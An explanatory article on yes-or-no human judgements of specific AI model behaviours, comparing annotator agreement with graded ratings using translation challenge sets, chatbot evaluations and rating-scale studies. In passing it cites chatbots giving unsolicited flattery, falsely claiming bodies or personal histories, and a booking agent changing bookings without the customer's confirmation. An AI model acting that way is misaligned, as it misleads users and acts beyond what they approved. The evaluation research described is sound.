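# Yes-or-no human judgements of specific AI model behaviour: annotator agreement and abstention

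## What is a yes-or-no judgement of a specific behaviour?

Researchers and companies test AI systems by giving them inputs and examining the responses. A program can do some of the examining, for example when the right answer is a number, but people have to judge much of the rest. One common method is to score each response for overall quality or helpfulness on a scale, say from 1 to 5. Another is to answer a single, narrow yes-or-no question about the response, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject or whether the chatbot claimed to have had a childhood.

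Evaluators use narrow yes-or-no questions in machine translation, in medical AI and in tests of whether chatbots follow rules. These fields use different terms for the same few things.

A *test item* is one input that an evaluator has prepared, such as a sentence to translate or a message to answer. An *output* is one system's response to one test item, so four systems and 100 items give 400 outputs. The *targeted behaviour* is the one specific behaviour that the item tests. An *annotator* is a person who judges outputs under written instructions. A *binary judgement* is an annotator's yes-or-no answer to whether an output shows the targeted behaviour. A *quality rating* is a score on a scale with several points, usually for a broad property of the whole output. Evaluators typically summarise a set of binary judgements as a *success rate*, the share of outputs that the annotators judged successful.

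### A narrow question and a two-way answer

A yes-or-no judgement of a specific behaviour concerns one identifiable thing in the output and has only two possible answers, with no midpoint. Because the narrow question and the two-way answer usually occur together, it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. Cases that have only one of these features help to separate their effects.

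*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) combined narrow questions with graded answers to test an AI system that holds video consultations with patients. Physicians wrote a separate checklist for each of 20 medical scenarios. In a back-pain case, for example, the doctor or the AI system had to ask about warning signs such as fevers, chills and intravenous drug use. Raters scored each item 0 if the behaviour was absent, 1 if it was partly present and 2 if it was fully adequate. On a separate general form, the same raters scored qualities such as the doctor's empathy from 1 to 5.

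AI safety datasets often use a two-valued label for a broad judgement. For example, the datasets in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) attach a two-valued safety label to each chatbot response. To choose the label, an annotator has to consider everything in the response that could do harm and then decide how much harm is too much. The annotator would weigh the same things to give a 1-to-5 rating, but here has to round the result to one of two values.

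| | Two-way answer | Graded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow question | Does the verb agree with its subject? | How fully did the doctor ask about the warning signs? (0 to 2) |
| Broad question | Is this response safe? | How good is this translation? (1 to 5) |

Restricting answers to yes or no does not by itself make annotators agree. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), annotators read conversations from systems of several AI agents and answered yes or no for each of four mechanisms of influence. When two annotators read the same conversation, their answers matched 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Recognising a mechanism of influence in a whole conversation takes a lot of interpretation, whatever the answer format.

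### The 2017 translation study

Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) combined the two features in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*. They published the instructions, every sentence and every individual judgement, so readers can follow the method from start to finish.

Neural networks were then replacing phrase-based translation systems, which assembled a translation from a large table of phrase pairs. Researchers could measure that the neural systems were better on average, but had more trouble saying what they were better at. To find out, Isabelle and colleagues used a challenge set, a small collection of hand-written sentences, each difficult in one known way.

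Their set has 108 short English sentences for translation into French. Each one targets a single point where a French sentence has to differ in structure from the English one. The points fall into three groups:

- Morpho-syntactic items concern information that French marks in the form of a word and English mostly does not. Verb endings are the main example.
- Lexico-syntactic items concern particular words that force a rearrangement. "John misses Mary" becomes "Mary manque à John", with the two people swapped.
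- Syntactic items concern constructions that one of the languages lacks. English can leave a preposition at the end, as in "the girl whom he was dancing with", while French has to move it forward.

With two exceptions, the writers chose words that occurred at least 100 times in their own systems' training text, so failures were unlikely to be due to unfamiliar vocabulary alone.

Four systems translated the set, producing 432 outputs. The researchers built two phrase-based systems and a neural one. The second phrase-based system had an extra component trained on a large body of French text. The fourth system was Google's public translation service, which had recently switched to neural translation. Three bilingual native speakers of French judged every output, for 1,296 judgements in total.

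For each English sentence, the annotators saw one yes-no question and a human reference translation with the relevant words highlighted. The four outputs appeared together, in random order and without the systems' names. Annotators were told that they would not be giving an overall rating and that they should ignore errors unrelated to the question. They could answer "not applicable" when a translation did not contain the tested phenomenon. All three annotators gave the same verdict on 89% of the outputs.

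#### One item in full

The paper's example is the sentence "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us." The subject, "calls", is plural, but the singular noun "mother" is next to the verb, so a system that matches the verb to the nearest noun will get the agreement wrong. The English verb doesn't help, because "should" has the same form in the singular and plural. The annotator answers the question "Is the subject-verb agreement correct (y/n)?" The reference translation is "Les appels répétés de sa mère auraient dû nous alerter", where "auraient" is the plural verb.

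The paper prints the outputs of three of the systems. All three begin with the same correct French for "The repeated calls from his mother" and then part ways:

- The first phrase-based system continued with "aurait dû nous a alertés". "Aurait" is singular, so the verdict is no. The rest of the phrase is garbled too, but that plays no part in the verdict.
- The researchers' neural system continued with "devraient nous avoir alertés". "Devraient" is plural, so the verdict is yes.
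- Google's system continued with "auraient dû nous alerter", exactly as in the reference. Yes again.

The neural system's "devraient nous avoir alertés" uses a different construction from the reference. A French reader might take it to mean that the calls have presumably alerted us by now, which loses the reproach in the English. Someone giving a quality rating would have to decide how much that matters, but the annotator here did not. Under the instructions, which used this kind of case as an example, a wrong tense or a badly chosen verb is irrelevant if the verb agrees.

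Under that rule, a translation can pass even when another part of it is wrong. Another item, "John believes Bill to be dishonest", tests whether the system recasts the last part as a full French clause. The researchers' neural system did so, but its translation said that John believes that the *draft law* is dishonest. At least two of the three annotators passed it, which was correct because the question was only about the clause.

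Isabelle and colleagues knew about this drawback. They kept the sentences short partly to leave less room for other errors, and they recommended the method as a supplement to measures of overall quality. In a follow-up, *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation*, Isabelle and Kuhn (2018) used the same format for 506 French sentences and stated explicitly that the answer to the yes-no question completely determines the outcome for the sentence. A success rate calculated this way measures only the targeted behaviours.

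#### The results beside BLEU

The usual measure at the time was BLEU, an automatic score for how closely the words and short word sequences in an output match those in a reference translation. The researchers computed BLEU for their three systems on a standard test set from 2014 and compared the scores with the success rates.

| System | Success rate, all items | Morpho-syntactic | Lexico-syntactic | Syntactic | BLEU |
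|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based 1 | 31% | 16% | 42% | 33% | 34.2 |
| Phrase-based 2 | 32% | 16% | 46% | 33% | 36.5 |
| Neural | 53% | 72% | 52% | 40% | 36.9 |
| Google neural | 68% | 65% | 62% | 75% | not measured |

These scores are for systems from 2016 and 2017 and don't show what machine translation can do today, but the relation between the columns still matters. The second phrase-based system, which had more French text, scored 2.3 BLEU points higher than the first but only 1 percentage point higher on the challenge set. The neural system scored only 0.4 BLEU points higher than the second phrase-based system but 21 percentage points higher on the challenge set. Because the neural system had the same training data as the first phrase-based system, the effect of changing the type of system can be compared with the effect of adding text. Adding text raised BLEU almost as much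 as switching to a neural network did (2.3 points against 2.7), although it barely improved the challenge-set score.

Breaking the results down by group shows differences that a single average would not show. Google's system was the best overall, but the researchers' much smaller neural system beat it on morpho-syntactic items, 72% to 65%, and fell far behind Google's on syntactic ones.

The table does not compare yes-or-no judgements with quality ratings, because BLEU involves no human judgement and the researchers computed it on different sentences. Isabelle and colleagues also picked their test items partly from long experience of what phrase-based systems do badly, so some lead for the neural systems was likely from the choice of items alone. The set is also small. Each system received 324 judgements, so the 1-point gain between the phrase-based systems is a difference of about three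 judgements.

### Yes-or-no judgements in 2025 and 2026

Yes-or-no questions are now commonly used to judge whether chatbots follow rules. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models against nine requirements for social behaviour. For instance, a chatbot should not give the user unsolicited praise or claim to have a body or a daily routine. The researchers collected 969 opening messages, most of them rewritten from real conversations, and identified which requirements each message might lead a model to break. This gave them 3,147 yes-or-no checks. A "yes" means that the model broke the requirement, so a lower rate is better. Violation rates ranged from 13.8% for Grok-4.7 to 67.3% for the older Grok-3.

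Another language model made most of those verdicts, and human annotators answered the same question for samples of the responses to check whether the model's verdicts were sound. In one sample of 180 responses, the two people who judged each response agreed on 86.7% of them. Dividing the work this way is now common. It reduces the number of human judgements in a study but makes each one more important, because the human sample is the evidence for trusting all the automatic verdicts.

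Some judgements now cover an AI agent's actions as well as its messages. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that books flights and must follow rules such as getting the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. An agent can break such a rule and still send a proper final message, so whoever judges it needs the whole record of the conversation and of the agent's actions in the booking system. The researchers used human labels to check the automatic verifiers that read those records.

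Medical evaluators often work with rubrics, lists of criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a language model graded 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, against 41,180 criteria. The typical overview had 12. Most criteria described content the overview should contain, and the rest described content it should avoid. To validate the grader, the study compared its verdicts with those in HealthBench, a benchmark for health conversations in which physicians had already marked criteria as met or not met for thousands of responses.

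Other studies record only whether a behaviour is present, without treating it as a success or a failure. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) looked for human-like behaviours in chatbot replies, such as claims to have a personal history or personal relationships. Thirty-seven human raters checked the verdicts of three language models on 924 exchanges, with three raters for each exchange. Such questions can be quite literal. Under the raters' instructions, "I love going on walks with my dad" counts because it implies that the speaker can walk and has a father, but telling someone else that walks with their dad sound like a great idea does not.

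The closest recent counterpart to the 2017 design may be *When Patients Cut In* (Ellis, Hazel and colleagues, 2026), which studied AI agents that question patients by phone after cataract surgery. A simulated patient interrupts the agent partway through its question about eye redness, and the judge decides, yes or no, whether the agent explicitly asked the question. As with the French verbs, nothing else in the conversation counts. A language model made most of these judgements, after the researchers had checked it against two human annotators on 60 conversations. The failure rate ranged from 0% to 83.3% across four AI models and two kinds of interruption.

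## Why might a narrow yes-or-no question be easier to answer consistently?

Isabelle and colleagues described the agreement among their three annotators as excellent, and several features of their format could explain it. With a narrow question, annotators have less to read and remember, and fewer aspects of an output to weigh against each other. A two-way answer also leaves them only one boundary to agree on and no middle option. Asking for a yes or no about overall quality brings only the benefits of the two-way answer, and it loses an amount of information that can be measured with a short calculation.

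### Four possible explanations

Someone who rates the overall quality of a translation has to combine several aspects into one number. Suppose two annotators, Anna and Ben, both think a translation deserves 5 out of 5 for grammar and 1 for meaning. Anna weights the two equally and gives the translation a 3. Ben weights meaning three times as heavily and gives it a 2. Their ratings differ even though they agree about both the grammar and the meaning, so reading more carefully would not help. Isabelle and colleagues made this point about their own questions, noting that an annotator who only has to check the verb has no need to "mentally average" over different aspects of the sentence.

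Annotators also know where to look when the question is narrow. In the 2017 study, they could often go straight to a single verb. They also didn't have to remember what kind of translation they had given a 3 an hour earlier. Because each item takes less effort, annotators should make fewer mistakes, especially late in a long session.

A yes-or-no answer also helps because it has only one boundary that annotators can place differently, while a five-point scale has four. Suppose Anna and Ben always form the same impression of an output, and these impressions are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Anna puts her boundaries at 20, 40, 60 and 80, and Ben, who is slightly stricter, puts his at 25, 45, 65 and 85. They will give different ratings whenever an impression falls between one of Anna's boundaries and Ben's matching one, which happens for 20% of outputs. If they answer yes or no instead, with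 cut-offs at 50 and 55, they disagree on only 5%.

Having only one boundary, between yes and no, raises the share of exact matches between Anna and Ben, but it does not bring their answers any closer on average. On the five-point scale they never differ by more than one point, which is a quarter of the scale's length, whereas a yes against a no is a disagreement across the whole scale. Averaged over all outputs, the gap between their answers is 5% of the scale's length in both cases.

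The last explanation is that a yes-or-no question has no middle option. An unsure annotator can choose 3 on a five-point scale, so a 3 can mean either "average" or "I don't know". Removing the middle option forces annotators to decide. This does not always improve agreement, because two unsure annotators who would both have chosen 3 now have to guess, and their guesses may differ.

Some evidence that evasion matters comes from market research. Dolnicar, Rossiter and Grün (2012) compared the stability of people's answers when they were asked in different ways which attributes they associate with a brand. Stability was 70% when people had to answer yes or no for every attribute, 59% on a seven-point scale and 41% in a "pick-any" format, where people could pick whichever attributes they wanted and ignore the rest. The pick-any format also allows only two outcomes for each attribute, so the number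 of options cannot explain the gap between 70% and 41%. The researchers' explanation was that the pick-any format lets people avoid reporting associations they have.

Offering only two answers also saves some effort by itself. Dolnicar, Grün and Leisch (2011), in *Quick, simple and reliable*, asked 148 Australian students whether each of 11 attributes, such as "greasy" or "cheap", applied to each of six fast-food chains. The students answered yes or no one week and used a six-point scale the next. The yes-or-no version took 4 minutes on average, and the six-point version took 6. About 70% of the students found the yes-or-no version easy, compared with 45% for the six-point version. The students already knew the questions when they used the six-point scale, so practice should have made it seem easier than it was.

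### What happens when annotators cut a broad impression in two

A simple statistical model can separate the effect of asking a narrow question from the effect of allowing only two answers. Anna and Ben now judge the same outputs but no longer form identical impressions. Their impressions have a correlation of r, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The two sets of impressions follow a bivariate normal distribution, the standard distribution for two correlated bell curves. Each annotator says yes to every output above their own median, and so says yes half the time.

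The rate at which they agree follows from some geometry:

1. Put both sets of impressions on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and call Anna's X and Ben's Y. Then Y = rX + √(1 − r²) × Z, where Z is another bell-curve quantity that is independent of X.
2. Plot each output as a point with coordinates X and Z. Because X and Z are independent and have the same bell curve, the cloud of points is round, and every direction from the centre is equally likely.
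3. Anna says yes on one side of the line X = 0. Ben says yes on one side of the line rX + √(1 − r²) × Z = 0. Both lines pass through the centre, and the angle between them is arccos(r).
4. Anna and Ben disagree when a point falls in either of the two opposite wedges between the lines. The wedges take up 2 × arccos(r) out of the full circle of 2π, so the share of disagreements is arccos(r)/π. The raw agreement is the rest, which equals 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.
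5. Two people who each say yes half the time would agree on half the outputs by luck. Kappa is a measure that puts chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, so here it is twice the raw agreement minus 1.

The result is:

kappa = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

When both annotators say yes half the time, kappa equals the ordinary correlation between their verdicts, so it is fair to compare it with r. Kappa is lower than r unless r is 0 or 1.

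*On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) gives the same formula for the correlation between two measurements after both are split at the mean. The paper also includes a simulation that happens to check the model. The researchers created scores for 10,000 people at each of several levels of reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than error. They then split the scores at the median and recalculated the reliability in three ways. One of these treats a person's true score as the average of many repeated yes-or-no results. Reliability in that sense is the correlation between two repeated verdicts, which the formula gives for Anna and Ben.

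| Correlation of impressions (r) | Raw agreement on yes or no | Kappa from the formula | Simulation by MacCallum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Reducing a broad impression to two categories makes the answers less reliable. Suppose Anna and Ben's impressions of overall quality correlate at 0.6. If they report only whether each output is above or below their median, the correlation between their answers drops to 0.41. A five-point scale loses much less. If they used all five points equally often, their ratings would correlate at about 0.55.

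Now suppose that a narrower question raises the correlation between their impressions to 0.9, because they no longer have to weigh grammar against meaning. Kappa for their yes-or-no answers is then 0.71, higher than the 0.55 for the five-point quality rating, even though the two-way answer still throws information away. The break-even point is a correlation of about 0.76. If narrowing the question doesn't lift the correlation from 0.6 to at least that level, the five-point rating of overall quality remains the more consistent of the two. (It may still be the wrong thing to measure, if the evaluator wants to know about verbs.)

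The values 0.6 and 0.9 are only illustrations, and the model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that both annotators say yes to exactly half the outputs. MacCallum and colleagues found that the loss grows as the cut-off moves away from the middle, so it would be larger for a behaviour that annotators rarely see. The model also leaves out abstentions and assumes that people form the same impression whether they expect to answer yes or no or to give a number. Perhaps the most important assumption is that the behaviour comes in degrees and most outputs fall near the middle, where a small difference in impression is enough to change the verdict.

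### When the annotators' cut-offs differ

So far Anna and Ben have been equally strict. In the next table, their impressions are still correlated at 0.9 and Anna's cut-off is still at her median, but Ben is stricter.

| Share of outputs to which Ben says yes | Raw agreement | Kappa | Disagreements in which Anna says yes and Ben says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.71 | 50% |
| 40% | 84% | 0.67 | 81% |
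| 30% | 78% | 0.56 | 95% |

In the bottom row, the difference in strictness cancels nearly all of the advantage over the five-point quality rating. Better perception would hardly help, because even if Anna and Ben had identical impressions, kappa could not rise above 0.60 with these cut-offs. The only remedy is to get them to use the same cut-off. The difference in strictness is also visible in the disagreements, since most of them run in one direction.

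People seem to draw the line between yes and no in different places. Dolnicar and colleagues calculated which point on the six-point scale best separated each student's yes answers from their no answers. The scale's wording put the dividing line in the middle, but that was the best fit for only 59% of students. For 21%, "applies a little bit" corresponded to a no. For about another 18%, a yes included at least one option worded as a denial, such as "does rather not apply".

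In *Pronoun Translation in English–French Machine Translation* (Hardmeier and Guillou, 2018), two native speakers of French judged whether translation systems had correctly translated individual English pronouns, such as "it" and "they". Both judged the same random sample of 228 translations, and kappa was 0.71. Hardmeier and Guillou counted 22 disagreements about pronouns. In half of the disagreements, which they give as 13 cases, the same annotator accepted the pronoun and the other rejected it. They suggested that one annotator was possibly slightly stricter.

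The published numbers are not quite consistent. Thirteen is more than half of 22, and the percentage printed next to the 22 is 12.28%, which is 28 out of 228. The annotators also disagreed 8 times about the translation of the noun that a pronoun refers to, and Hardmeier and Guillou say that 31 translations had at least one of the two kinds of disagreement. But 22 and 8 add up to only 30, so the true number of pronoun disagreements was probably 28. Either way, the evidence for a difference in strictness is weak, because 22 coin tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 9 about half the time.

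Cut-offs matter for narrow questions too. In the study, English speakers often referred to an organisation as "they", which the systems usually translated as the plural "ils". Both annotators considered that ungrammatical for names such as the National Ignition Facility. But French speakers occasionally use "ils" this way in informal speech, and in some cases the annotators were reluctant to reject it. Although the question concerned a single word, the annotators still had to decide how odd a pronoun could sound before it counted as wrong.

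### What research on rating scales found

Psychologists have argued since at least the 1920s about how many options a rating scale should have. Much of their evidence counts against having only two.

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, most of them students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Everyone rated the same five things, such as promptness of service, on scales of every length from 2 to 11 points and on a 101-point scale from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. The correlation between the two occasions was 0.88 for the two-point scale and 0.86 for the three-point scale. It rose to 0.94 for the eight- and nine-point scales, then fell to 0.90 for the 101-point scale. The correlation for the two-point scale was statistically significantly lower than for scales with six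 to ten points. Respondents found the two-point scale quick to use, but gave it only 18 out of 100 for how adequately it let them express their feelings, compared with 79 for the 101-point scale.

Preston and Colman measured whether people agreed with their own earlier answers, but agreement between different people is closer to what evaluators need. Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985), in *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories*, simulated two raters scoring 200 cases on scales with between 2 and 100 categories, repeating each set-up 10,000 times. Chance-corrected agreement was always lowest with two categories, rose steeply up to seven and then levelled off. In one typical set-up it was 0.54 with seven categories and 0.59 with 100. Bandalos and Enders (1996), in *The Effects of Nonnormality and Number of Response Categories on Reliability*, also found by simulation that reliability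 rose with the number of scale points, with maximum gains at five or seven.

The simulation by Cicchetti and colleagues puts two-way answers at a disadvantage, though. They fixed the share of exact matches in advance, at 30%, 50%, 60% or 70%, and used the same share for every scale length. A 60% match rate is impressive with 100 categories, but with two equally common categories it is only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance, and gives a kappa of only 0.2. Real annotators would match more often if they had fewer categories, as Anna and Ben did when they went from 80% to 95% by giving up the five-point scale. The simulation leaves out this effect, which is the main way a two-way answer could help.

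MacCallum and colleagues criticized the practice of splitting scale measurements into high and low. They found it in 110 of 958 articles in three psychology journals, and researchers had justified it in only a fifth of those cases. Splitting one of two related measurements at the median weakens the correlation between them by about 20%. For a test of whether the two are related, that is like discarding 36% of the sample. The simulation described above also showed that, under the standard theory of measurement, splitting a rough score makes it rougher. A score with a reliability of 0.80 fell to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on the definition of the true score. This was their answer to colleagues who had defended splitting on the grounds that people's scores are too rough to distinguish a 3 from a 4 but good enough to distinguish high from low.

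There is also evidence in favour of two-way answers. Preston and Colman's review lists many earlier experiments in which reliability hardly depended on the number of options. Their own results were mixed. They found no significant difference between any of the scales when they measured how consistent the answers to the five questions were with each other, rather than how consistent they were when repeated. This may be why Dolnicar and colleagues' review counts Preston and Colman's study among those in which the number of options made no difference to reliability.

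Dolnicar and colleagues raised the more basic objection that several studies never asked a yes-or-no question. The researchers in those studies collected graded answers and later split them into yes and no at a point they chose. Because personal cut-offs vary so much, the result can differ from what the same people would have said if asked directly. In a follow-up, Dolnicar and colleagues therefore gave 46 people the yes-or-no questionnaire twice and 35 people the six-point one twice. In both formats, people accepted 88.9% of the attributes the second time that they had accepted the first time. To make this comparison, Dolnicar and colleagues had to reduce the six-point answers to yes or no at the midpoint. The result therefore shows that direct yes-or-no answers were as repeatable as the reduced six-point answers, but not how they compare with the full six-point answers.

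In another experiment, Dolnicar and Leisch (2012), in *One legacy of Mazanec*, gave 100 people a yes-or-no questionnaire about fast-food restaurants and another 100 a seven-point version. The yes-or-no answers were more stable, quicker to give and more closely related to people's stated preferences among the restaurants. Most of this favourable evidence comes from one group of researchers and from questions about brands. Dolnicar and Grün (2005), in *Answer format effects revisited*, found that the effect of the answer format depended on what the questions measured. For human judgements of language, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, cite earlier work in which finer scales tended to give more consistent ratings than coarse or binary ones.

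Nearly all of this research, on both sides, concerns things that come in degrees, such as satisfaction with a restaurant or the severity of a symptom. Cicchetti and colleagues restricted their conclusions to scales with an underlying continuum, and excluded cases like classifying lymphatic cancers into distinct types. MacCallum and colleagues allowed two rare exceptions to their case against splitting. Splitting can be justified when a suitable statistical analysis shows two distinct groups with a clear point between them, or when a large share of cases sit at one extreme, as with cigarettes smoked per day, where zero separates non-smokers from smokers.

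Subject-verb agreement in French looks like one of the exceptions. The verb is either singular or plural, so a yes-or-no answer loses hardly any information. Annotators may misread the verb, but they don't have to judge a matter of degree. Viswanathan and Sudman (1992), in *Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Response*, argued that a scale should have as many options as are meaningful to the people using it, and for the French verb that number is two. Unsolicited praise from a chatbot, however, ranges from a polite "good question" to outright flattery. A yes-or-no question about it is narrow but still divides a continuum, and annotators will agree only if they know where the dividing point is.

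## What do direct comparisons with graded ratings show?

Several research groups have had people judge the same AI outputs with both narrow yes-or-no questions and graded ratings. Annotators usually agreed more on the yes-or-no questions, sometimes much more. But most of these studies changed the question and the number of possible answers together, so their results cannot show which change raised agreement. Some also added up many yes-or-no answers before measuring agreement, which brings annotators' scores closer together even if they disagree on individual answers.

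### Changing the question and the scale together

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), one of the most tightly controlled comparisons, tests whether chatbots follow instructions. It breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half positive and half negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its eight questions include whether each review is one sentence long and whether the summary has two sentences. Minor lapses count, so the answer to the first of these is no if even one review runs to two sentences.

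Three experts judged five language models' responses to 50 of the instructions. They first scored each response from 1 to 5 and then answered the yes-or-no questions about it. Because a score is hard to compare with a set of yes-or-no answers, Qin and colleagues used each kind of judgement to work out which model in every pair an expert had rated higher on each instruction, or whether the two were tied. They then measured the three experts' agreement on these outcomes with a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Kappa was 0.28 with the 1-to-5 scores and 0.53 with the yes-or-no answers.

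The same people judged the same responses, so the gap cannot come from one group being more careful or one set of responses being easier. It could come from the order of the questions. The experts always gave their scores first, to keep the detailed questions from influencing the scores, so they already knew each response when they reached the yes-or-no questions.

In a larger study, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, compared four ways of judging open-ended conversation. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, averaging 30 messages each. Annotators who had not taken part then did four things:

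- They answered yes or no about 16 behaviours for every chatbot message, such as whether it contradicts something the chatbot said earlier.
- They rated every chatbot message from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as consistency and relevance.
- They rated whole conversations from 1 to 5 on the same eight qualities.
- They compared two whole conversations and chose the better one on each quality.

A second annotator repeated the judgements for 100 of the conversations. Finch and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa. Most of the yes-or-no labels had a higher alpha than most of the labels in the other three methods.

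More preparation also went into the yes-or-no labels. Finch and colleagues revised the definitions over several rounds, partly to raise agreement, and annotators had to pass a training exercise before using the labels. The eight rated qualities were taken from an earlier survey of the field. Careful wording and training may therefore explain some of the difference.

High agreement is not much use if the judgements can't distinguish one system from another. Finch and colleagues therefore counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots differed significantly on each label at the 5% level, with 32 conversations per chatbot. The table gives the average of these counts for each method and the median time an annotator needed per conversation.

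| Method | Chatbot pairs that differed (out of 6) | Minutes per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, each message | 3.3 | 15.2 |
| 1 to 5, each message | 3.3 | 19.9 |
| 1 to 5, whole conversation | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Choice between two conversations | 0.8 | 4.4 |

(The 15.2 minutes are for the final selection of yes-or-no labels that Finch and colleagues recommended, not for all 16.)

By this measure, judging message by message made more difference than replacing ratings with yes or no, but results varied a lot around the averages. All six pairs of chatbots differed in how often they got facts wrong, but none differed in how often they were insulting or hateful, because the chatbots almost never were. The yes-or-no labels did better than the message ratings on consistency, since five pairs differed in self-contradiction and three in needless repetition, but only two in rated consistency.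 The message ratings did slightly better on relevance.

The students had rated the overall quality of their own conversations. Yes-or-no labels for behaviours such as self-contradiction and lack of empathy generally predicted those ratings better than the annotators' 1-to-5 ratings of similar qualities did. So the higher agreement on yes-or-no labels did not come simply from asking about trivial things.

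The third comparison is about factual errors in long summaries. For *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) reviewed 162 papers on long summaries, of which only 44 had people judge the summaries. Of those, 37 had annotators judge each summary as a whole, and only 12 reported how well the annotators agreed. They then tried a finer method on 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. They split each summary into short units, mostly clauses, and asked annotators whether the source supported each one. A summary's score was the share of its units that the annotator judged to be supported.

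Three annotators judged each summary by each method. With all scores converted to a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators averaged 14.0 points for whole-summary ratings and 7.8 for the clause method. The gap was widest for the stories (18.5 versus 6.8). It was smaller for the biomedical summaries (11.8 versus 7.3), and smaller still when the researchers prevented the summarising systems from copying long phrases out of the article (11.7 versus 9.3).

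The story ratings came from an earlier study by other researchers, with different annotators and a scale from 1 to 100. The biomedical ratings used a five-point scale. The story comparison showed the largest improvement, but its yes-or-no and graded conditions also differed in the most ways.

### How much of the gap comes from averaging?

The clause method would have produced a smaller spread even if the annotators had disagreed badly about the clauses. Suppose a summary has 25 clauses, which is plausible for a text of a little over 200 words, and three annotators toss a coin for each clause instead of reading it. Each annotator's score is then the average of 25 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10, or 10 points on a 100-point scale. With only three annotators, the sample standard deviation would average about 9 points.

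If annotators tossed a coin for each clause, the spread between their total scores would be well below the 14.0 points for people who read and rated whole summaries, and not far above the 7.8 for people who read the clauses. With 100 clauses, the coin-tossers' spread would fall to about 4 points. A small spread between total scores therefore cannot show that annotators agreed about the individual clauses.

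In both collections, the clause scores ranked the human-written summaries and the two systems in the same order as the whole-summary ratings did. Random scores would have only a 1 in 36 chance of matching both times, so the real annotators were evidently not answering at random.

Evaluators benefit from a steadier total, whatever its cause, because they usually report the total. But they could also steady the whole-summary ratings by averaging over more people. The mean of four independent ratings has half the standard deviation of a single rating, so the standard deviation would fall from 14.0 to 7.0.

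*Consultation Checklists* (Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect of totals on real verdicts about medical notes. One clinician listened to recordings of 20 consultations and listed every fact that came up. Three other clinicians used these lists to judge AI-written notes on the same consultations, marking each listed fact as present in the note or absent, and each statement in the note as correct or incorrect.

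Savkov and colleagues calculated alpha from the same verdicts in two ways, by comparing the clinicians item by item and by comparing only the counts.

| Verdict | Alpha, item by item | Alpha, counts |
|---|---|---|
| Present or absent | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Correct or incorrect | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Two clinicians who each find five facts missing from a note have the same count even if the facts are different. Counts also tend to differ a lot between notes because some notes leave out more than others, and clinicians can easily agree on such large differences. For present-or-absent judgements, comparing counts raised alpha by 0.23, about as much as yes-or-no questions raised kappa in the study by Qin and colleagues.

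Averaging does not seem to explain the result of Qin and colleagues, however. If it did, their yes-or-no method should have gained most on instructions with many questions. Their benchmark averages 2.7 questions per instruction in its easy half and 6.3 in its hard half, but kappa rose more on 25 easy instructions (from 0.24 to 0.54) than on 25 hard ones (from 0.30 to 0.49). The paper's introduction says the advantage was found particularly on the hard half, but its table shows the opposite. With so few instructions, the difference between the halves could be chance, but it does not support averaging as the explanation.

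### Fewer answers to the same question

A study has to keep the question fixed to isolate the effect of the number of answer options. Two papers from 2026 come close, because they report agreement on a five-level scale and again after merging the levels into two. They seem to reach opposite conclusions.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied Minerva-7B, an Italian language model that sometimes repeats a falsehood from the user's question even though its internal activity contains signs of the right answer. They removed the falsehood from that internal activity and had two people judge whether the model's answer improved. On the 25 outputs that mattered most, the annotators agreed on 68% using all five labels, with a kappa of 0.54. Merging the labels into corrected and not corrected raised agreement to 84% and kappa to 0.68.

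The number of disagreements fell from eight to four. The five labels (corrected, partly corrected, unchanged, worse, and correct from the start) were also more types of outcome than points on a scale. The annotators had trouble distinguishing partly corrected, unchanged and worse answers, and merging the labels removed disagreements about which of those three applied.

The same study shows how two-way agreement can hide a poor annotator. In an earlier round, when one of the two annotators was a language model, two-way kappa was higher, at 0.76, but kappa on all five labels was lower, at 0.42. The language model had never used two of the five labels, which two-way kappa could not reveal. Davide and Collovà replaced the model with a person.

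The second paper, *TADDLE* (Duan and Li, 2026), is about AI-written reviews of machine-learning papers. Duan and Li had two annotators score the quality of 90 such reviews from 1 to 5, then merged the scores into pass (4 or above) and fail.

| Measure of agreement | Five points | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 57.8% | 84.4% |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.56 | 0.64 |

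The annotators gave different scores to 38 reviews. Merging the scores into pass or fail turned 24 of those disagreements into exact matches, because both scores were on the same side of the pass mark.

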